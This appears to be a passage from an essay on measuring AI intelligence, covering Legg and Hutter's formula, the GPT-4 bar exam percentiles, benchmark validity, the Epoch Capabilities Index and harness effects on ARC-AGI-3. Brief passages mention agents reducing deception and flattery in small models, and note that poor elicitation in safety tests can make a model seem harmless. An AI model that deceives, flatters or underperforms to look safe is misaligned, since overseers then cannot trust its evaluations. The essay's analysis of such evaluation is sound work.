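Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to be a test. They compare intelligence to randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern of any kind, which no finite set of tests can establish. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes certain tests, someone could build a sequence with a pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to keep the strict definition and look for better tests. This is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but anyone who wants to check a forecast still needs a test.

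The formula also has no term for the time, memory or energy an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left these out on purpose, because we don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They regarded efficiency as important but separate from intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later objected, asking how a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. The formula does reward agents that need few observations to learn, but unlike Chollet's definition, it doesn't try to discount what an agent knew beforehand.

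The formula has no penalty for computation, so a lookup table can score extremely well. Leike and Hutter showed this for a version of the formula that discounts later rewards. An agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough opening period can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It can then repeat one action forever, because the remaining rewards count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter would accept this result, and for some purposes they would be right to. But an employer deciding whether to replace staff cares about the cost of computation, so a forecast of AI's effect on jobs has to include it.

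### Goals as part of intelligence

Critics can also object that the formula makes pursuing goals part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter considered an agent that was intelligent but had no goals, or no wish to act on them. They set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have "no practical consequence".

An example from Leike and Hutter shows that the formula doesn't measure latent ability. AIXI has a "twin sister" that makes the same kind of calculation but chooses the action with the *lowest* expected reward. This twin gets the lowest score of any agent, below one that acts at random, although scoring that low takes as much foresight as getting the highest score. If intelligence is latent ability, the two are equally intelligent. A tester could discover this by reversing the rewards, but the formula scores only what an agent does with the rewards as they stand.

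Arguments about the risk from AI often define intelligence as success in achieving goals. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goals come from the environment, so a high score shows that an agent is good at pursuing rewards that someone else has set, but not what goals it would pursue if nobody set any.

### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for machines, people and animals at any level of ability. Ordinary IQ tests were unsuitable because some simple programs had scored about as well as people when Sanghi and Dowe tested them in 2003.

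Their test uses a limited sample of environments and a limited number of turns in each. They replaced K with a measure that a computer can calculate, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time. An environment that takes a thousand times as long to respond counts as about ten bits more complex. They also excluded environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its rewards. Such environments are often very simple, so Legg and Hutter's formula can give them a lot of weight even though they reveal nothing about the agent.

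Rewards run from −1 to 1, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe chose "balanced" environments, in which an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0. One example has three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing a cell's button earns 1 for the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The black ball never appears in the first cell, so an agent that always presses the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing the second or third button averages −0.25, and an agent that has worked out the rule for where the balls appear earns 1 every time.

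The test adjusts the complexity of the environments to the examinee. It can stop at any moment, and the score becomes more accurate the longer it runs. Some versions take the examinee's speed into account. This design deals with uncomputability and partly with the amount of computation required. The tester still has to choose a reference machine, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected the choice to matter less as the sample grew. The score also still depends on whether the examinee pursues the rewards.

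*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a thesis written in Spanish, used an early version of such a test to compare AI algorithms with humans, with disappointing results. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", which is a failure of construct validity. They did not think the results ruled out a universal test, in which every examinee would face the same task through an interface suited to that examinee.

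## GPT-4's bar exam result and the claim of PhD-level AI

AI companies have usually described their models in more familiar terms than Legg and Hutter's formula, often by their results on exams written for people. The best-known example is the US bar exam, which law graduates normally have to pass before they can practise.

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and reported that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, 80 percentile points above the score of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure and discussed what it meant for the legal profession.

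### One score, several percentiles

Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to trace the source of the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report cited no source for this one. The researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam mentioned a chart from a recent sitting in a footnote. People usually consult charts from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

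Martínez compared GPT-4's reported score, 298 out of 400, with several groups. These are its approximate percentiles:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The 45 in the last row follows from the row above. On Martínez's estimates, about 31 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62 score below GPT-4. So of the 69 who pass, 31 score below GPT-4, which is 45%. (His abstract says 48%, which doesn't fit his other figures.)

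The researchers who ran the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez accepted that GPT-4 had passed, because it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. He had more serious doubts about the essays, which make up half the exam. The graders were lawyers, but they reported no official marking scheme and no training in grading this exam, and at first they did not grade blind. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland, and nobody knows what marks those had received. If the essay score was nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would rank below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

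When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, close to the original 75.7%. Its score varied with the instructions, from 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question to 79.5% with a prompt that included sample questions and explained answers. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The higher score is the better estimate of GPT-4's latent ability, because the lower one shows only what it did without examples or explanations. AI researchers call the effort to get the best result out of a model *elicitation*.

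### Why an exam can be valid for people and not for machines

Even an undisputed 90th-percentile score would not have shown that GPT-4 was a better lawyer than most lawyers. Martínez points out that the exam doesn't cover the law of any particular state and that practising lawyers don't spend their time answering multiple-choice questions.

These faults matter less for people, because those who do well on the exam tend to have abilities it doesn't test. Someone who passes the bar can usually also follow a long meeting, remember what a client said last week and notice when a story doesn't make sense, so the examiners can leave these abilities untested.

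How well a test score predicts an untested ability depends on how strongly the two correlate. In people, broad mental abilities typically correlate at about 0.6, so someone who is two standard deviations above average in one (roughly the top 2%) will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above average in another (about the top 12%). Researchers have to measure the correlation in machines before they can make the same inference about them.

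Some abilities that go together in people were clearly only weakly linked in GPT-4. It scored higher than most qualified lawyers on the bar exam's multiple-choice section but lower than most of them on the essays. OpenAI put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high-school students take. It also couldn't remember one conversation in the next, as most lawyers must to do their job.

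Martínez adds that people take the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it effectively took the exam "open-book". Human candidates memorise a lot too, so this is a difference of degree, but it matters because a person who has memorised less has to reason more to reach the same score.

An exam's validity depends on the population taking it. The bar exam may be a reasonable test of law graduates but a poor test of language models, even if both answer the same questions under the same conditions.

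### Achievement, expertise and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai define *intelligence* as the capacity to achieve novel goals, *achievement* as how far someone has realised that capacity in one field through teaching or practice, and *expertise* as exceptional mastery after long experience. They class the bar exam as a test of achievement rather than intelligence, whoever takes it, because candidates study for it. This objection would stand even if GPT-4 had written brilliant essays. In people, intelligence and academic achievement are correlated but share less than half of their variation.

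Practice can also spoil a test that psychologists designed to measure intelligence. In Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, people complete 36 visual patterns. In one experiment, people took the test three times at intervals of about 45 days and got roughly two more questions right each time. Other studies found that such gains came from familiarity and better test-taking strategy, not from better reasoning. For this reason, publishers restrict access to many intelligence tests. AI developers, by contrast, have often trained systems on puzzles of this kind. According to one review of those systems, the 60 puzzles in another version of Raven's test were too few to train on.

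Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but far less evidence of intelligence. The distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply because every task is partly new and partly familiar. Evidence of achievement is enough to support a forecast that AI will take over routine contracts, but a forecast that it will cope with cases unlike any in its training requires evidence of intelligence.

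### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Benchmarks designed for AI raise similar doubts. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword and to 522 with a language model, then chose the final set by hand. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded which ability its creators wanted to measure, the tasks and scoring they used, and what they claimed about the results.

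About 78% of the papers defined the ability being measured, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers estimated uncertainty or used a statistical test when comparing results, and only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are manageable by hand. A model's score on them may not predict how it does with larger numbers.

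The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper, and they did not cover benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. A benchmark can also be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, so someone has to look at the scores to find out.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They relied on the principle from psychology that two tests of the same ability should rank the models in much the same order, while tests of different abilities should agree less. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks failed this check, because a model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

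The scoring method mattered too. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. One social bias benchmark behaved more like a reasoning test. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, so a model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly.

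Desai and colleagues did not separate out a general ability that might raise scores on everything. Their results could therefore mean either that benchmark designers have failed to isolate reasoning from knowledge or that the two rise and fall together in language models. The second explanation would support inferring untested abilities from tested ones.

### A common factor in AI scores

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, whereas 0.45 to 0.50 is typical of mental tests in people. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

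Several researchers have looked for a single factor behind these correlations, similar to *g* in humans. *g* typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in people's scores. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

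There is good evidence that the factor exists, but its cause is less clear. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill because both increase with age. AI models also differ in age and size, and a model from 2020 does worse than one from 2025 on almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks with sparse data from a wide span of years will show higher correlations for this reason.

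Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. When he included size separately in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared. But Gignac and Szodorai describe an earlier analysis of 1,232 models in which the factor correlated only 0.49 with size. The factor could also reflect both size and some general ability, if larger models score better because they have more of that ability.

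The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He had only eight models for the earlier period and four for the later, so this is a hint at most. *On the Measure of a Model* reports another exception, in which models that did better on ARC-AGI, a test of new learning, did not necessarily give the answers people preferred.

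Ilić and Gignac were cautious about calling their factor intelligence, and suggested that it might be general achievement. A developer with plenty of money and data can improve a model on many benchmarks at once, just as a student with good teachers in every subject will get good marks in all of them. We can't tell from the correlations whether the factor is intelligence or achievement. The correlations also compare AI models only with one another, so a model could come first on every test and still do worse than an average person on some of them.

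### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used summary of this common factor is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain how it compares models that have never taken the same test. Such comparisons are needed because companies stop using a benchmark once their models get nearly everything right. If model A shares one benchmark with model B, and B shares another with C, then A and C can be compared through B.

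The formula assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is high if its questions are all about equally hard.
- σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

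A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 73% and a model two units above gets 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, the index's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

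Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Their formula still fitted well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, explaining 81% of the variation on average. Its errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* takes its title from what remains after removing the common factor.

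Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The scale has no maximum. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend.

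The gaps between scores have no fixed meaning, so Fable's 24-point lead over GPT-5 doesn't necessarily mean a bigger advance than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, explains that the size of each step depends on the statistical assumptions, as with IQ. We can still say with some confidence that 174 is better than 150. But the scale has no human reference point, so someone who claims that 174 is "PhD-level" needs other evidence.

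### Problems without an answer key

Sceptics can no longer explain the best results by saying that the model had seen something very similar in training, as they could with almost any impressive score until recently. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The calculations were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and the model solved them for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers were counted as wrong until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

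This comes close to meeting Gignac and Szodorai's own standard, which requires a novel task, the same procedure for everyone and answers that examiners can check objectively. Physicists, like the model, have read about the methods they use. Objecting that only the problems were new would therefore also rule out every trained scientist's work as evidence of intelligence.

AI has helped to solve mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew, so the answers could not have been leaked to it. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim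 hinges on one sphere*, the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

GPT-4's bar exam answers were indirect evidence that it could do a lawyer's work. A new proof is much more direct evidence that a model can do a mathematician's work, because it is itself a piece of that work. It is strong evidence of latent ability, since luck and memorisation are poor explanations for it. It is weaker evidence of learning ability, because these models had an enormous amount of training beforehand.

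Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes four scholars there, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, who go further and argue that current language models already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. Research results strengthen their case for the depth of the models' abilities but add less to the case for breadth, because mathematics and theoretical physics are unusually easy to learn from text and to check.

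### What "PhD-level" leaves out

OpenAI compared its models with PhD holders well before the models produced results like these. In September 2024 it reported that its o1 model had outscored people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in every respect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in August 2025, when he compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert.

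Universities award PhDs for original research, which usually takes several years. Candidates learn to choose a problem that is both worth solving and possible to solve, to give up on ideas that aren't working, and to judge other people's research. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning that PhD holders usually have, so "PhD-level" was at first a claim about a proxy, much like the bar exam result. The discoveries of 2026 are much better evidence because they are original research.

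Solving a famous problem reveals little about an AI's ability to choose problems. The Riemann hypothesis was famous because generations of mathematicians had already decided that it mattered. The same is true of the search for a deterministic method that finds the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size. That problem had been open for decades when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method in November 2026. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

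AI can also come up with good research ideas when people have set the goal and can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), describes how AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

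Models have done much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50% and would reach 60% or more about one time in thirty. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

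GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it supplied the ideas for the network result. We would expect a human researcher with that much ability to have at least some sense of which proposals are promising. TASTE is a small test in one field, and its right answers are only expert opinions, on which people also disagree. Still, anyone who wants such a model to decide which safety research to fund should test it on that task rather than rely on its record in mathematics.

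## ARC-AGI and GPT-6 Astra: intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. A model and a mathematician who prove the same theorem have shown the same skill, but the model may have needed far more training to acquire it, and Chollet's definition takes that difference into account. He did not claim that this was the only correct definition. He wanted to give researchers a target, because he thought that comparing AI with people at board games and video games had encouraged the wrong kind of progress.

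### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the *skill program* it produces, which is a fixed procedure for one task. The learner revises the program during training in response to feedback. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner. With a game-playing network, the learner is the method that builds and trains the network, and the finished network is the skill program.

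For each task, the formula compares what the system had to work out for itself with the information it already had or received:

Intelligence = average over tasks of ω × θ × Σ [ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value we place on solving it.
- C is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.
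- G is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of a good solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest procedure that fits its training. (Chollet's wording describes the share that these do explain, but his formula gives the share they don't.)
- P stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system has before training.
- E stands for *experience*, the new and relevant information that it receives during training.

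Chollet measures G, P and E by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did with environments. Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A novice system starts with 100 of those bits, picks up 300 in training and works out the other 600. Its result for the task is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. A well-prepared system starts with 700 bits, picks up 100 and works out 200, which gives 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.25. If both reach the same skill, the novice is six times as intelligent by this measure. Prior knowledge lowers the result by adding to the denominator and leaving less to work out.

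Block's lookup table would score zero, but irrelevant knowledge barely lowers a system's score. For example, a model that has memorised an encyclopedia loses no points on a task where the encyclopedia is useless.

Nobody can calculate the result exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score. The result also depends on which tasks we include and how much we value them. Chollet, who thought a single absolute scale for all possible minds was out of reach, accepted this dependence and chose tasks that matter to people. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that doing so is a sign of intelligence. A test of intelligence only needs to measure a sign of it.

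Chollet drew practical rules from the formula. To compare a person with a machine fairly, a tester should choose tasks that both can learn, set a level of skill, make sure both start with similar knowledge, and then see which needs less experience to reach it. The tasks should be new to the machine and to its developers, and more training data should not raise the score.

### From puzzles to games

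Chollet built a test along these lines, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker gets a new grid and has to draw its partner, with the right size and every square correct. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The puzzles involve no words or cultural symbols and assume only the basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

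Language models took four years to get from 0% on these puzzles with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, reported these scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The same article announced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%.

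ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with simple video games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what the goal is. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player sees only coloured squares, some of which move. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, half for testing companies' models and half for its competition.

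The score depends on *action efficiency*, the number of moves a player needs to finish a level the first time they see it. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. For each level, the testers divide the human number of moves by the AI's and square the result. An AI that needs 20 moves where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The testers cap each level's score slightly above the human level so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a player who matches the human number of moves on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%.

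ARC Prize got the human figures by paying 486 members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people in ten solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. A score of 100% represents the performance of a typical *successful* player. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI could therefore outperform most people and still score far below 100%.

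### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize then studied 160 game runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize attributed the failures to faulty reasoning. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

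Bigio and Sanders of OpenAI thought 7.8% was strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so they looked at how it had played. Much of the trouble came from the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it a task, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves with short comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 screens.

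OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 2 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the private games for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own settings to preserve reasoning and summarise long records. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

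| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

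Other companies soon caught up, and by mid-November ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. The gap between harnesses remained when the foundation announced its yearly results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%.

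The same announcement covered the foundation's competition, in which entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24%. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but nobody earned that track's grand prize.

### Hidden ability or outside help?

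Astra's two best scores differ by 37 points, although the model was identical in both cases. The standard harness may have hidden an ability the model had, or the adapter may have supplied something the model lacked.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine's failure is weak evidence that it lacks competence if it worked under limits that people did not face. He proposed equalizing the limits, either by imposing the machine's limits on people or by imposing people's limits on the machine.

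For ARC-AGI-3, that would mean giving people the conditions that GPT-5.6 Sol had in July. After each move, a new player would take over, with a list of recent moves and a few short comments. Such a team would surely do much worse than one person playing alone, and nobody would attribute that to poor reasoning. ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories throughout. They had no notepad, though, so the standard harness also gives models an aid that the testers lacked.

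In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two mistakes in judging language models. The first is to overlook circumstances that prevent a competent system from performing well. ARC Prize's diagnosis in the spring may have been partly this mistake, although GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% once it could remember its reasoning, so memory was not the whole problem. The second is to dismiss a success because the system achieved it differently from how a human would. It would be odd, for example, to disqualify Astra because its memory consists of stored text rather than brain cells.

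But some help does come from outside the model. ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, so its score doesn't measure the model's ability. Other harnesses contain strategies that engineers devised after studying the games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. Their paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported about 99% with Claude models in July, when the best official scores were far lower. If a game went badly, they ran it again with another model and kept the better score.

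In cases like these, some of the intelligence may belong to the engineers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used a fairly small open model and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The model kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to many design choices rather than any single component, so it is hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model.

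The provider adapter is different because it contains no information about the games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products, and ARC Prize tested them on games that are not public. In terms of Harding and Sharadin's example of Kevin and his vases, the harness that replays human moves is like giving Kevin the labels, while the adapter is more like turning on the lights. Chollet seems to agree. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers, provided that everyone reports the settings and the cost.

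Chollet's own definition also supports this. His formula describes a system that updates an internal state after every step, and he says explicitly that the definition includes memory. Astra's parameters do not change while it plays, so anything it learns about a game exists only in the text it can still see. If a tester removes that text, Astra loses part of what it learned, and the test no longer measures how efficiently it learns.

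The results without reasoning are the best evidence that memory made the difference. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain must have come from how the adapter kept and condensed the record of the game.

ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. Choosing good notes is a real ability that people use at work all the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 appears to be better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 62.7% is not just a mistake in the test. The common interface also allows a direct comparison between companies' models. The adapters make that comparison harder.

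The two scores are therefore useful for different purposes. The score with the adapter is the better estimate of latent ability. It is also more useful for forecasting, because customers will use the model with its memory switched on, and for safety tests, where poor elicitation can make a model seem harmless.

### What an action count leaves out

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI would still need more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. The foundation observed that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

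In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, which suggests that it was not just trying moves until something worked. One line, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn number, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. The two best entries in a 2025 trial of the test instead explored as many moves as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance, and the better of them scored 12.58%.

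Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed. But the denominator in Chollet's formula is prior knowledge plus experience, and the test does not measure prior knowledge. Suppose a person has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, for a total of 0.5, while Astra needs only 0.2 of experience. If Astra's priors are also 0.1, its total is 0.3 and it is the more efficient learner. If its training gave it priors of 0.5, its total is 0.7 and the person is more efficient. The two would be equal if Astra's priors were 0.3, ignoring that higher priors would also lower its score by leaving it less to work out.

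ARC Prize tries to limit the relevant knowledge a system has beforehand by making the games unfamiliar. Its designers avoid making games that resemble existing ones, and they treated two of their own games as too similar if a single program could solve both in less than half the length of two separate programs. The private games also use many mechanics that do not appear in the public ones. Memorised answers are therefore a poor explanation for Astra's score.

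Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. A company can have a model generate millions of new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the correct code numbers for ARC's colours, although ARC Prize had not supplied them. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. Its article on Astra doesn't estimate how much similar practice that model had.

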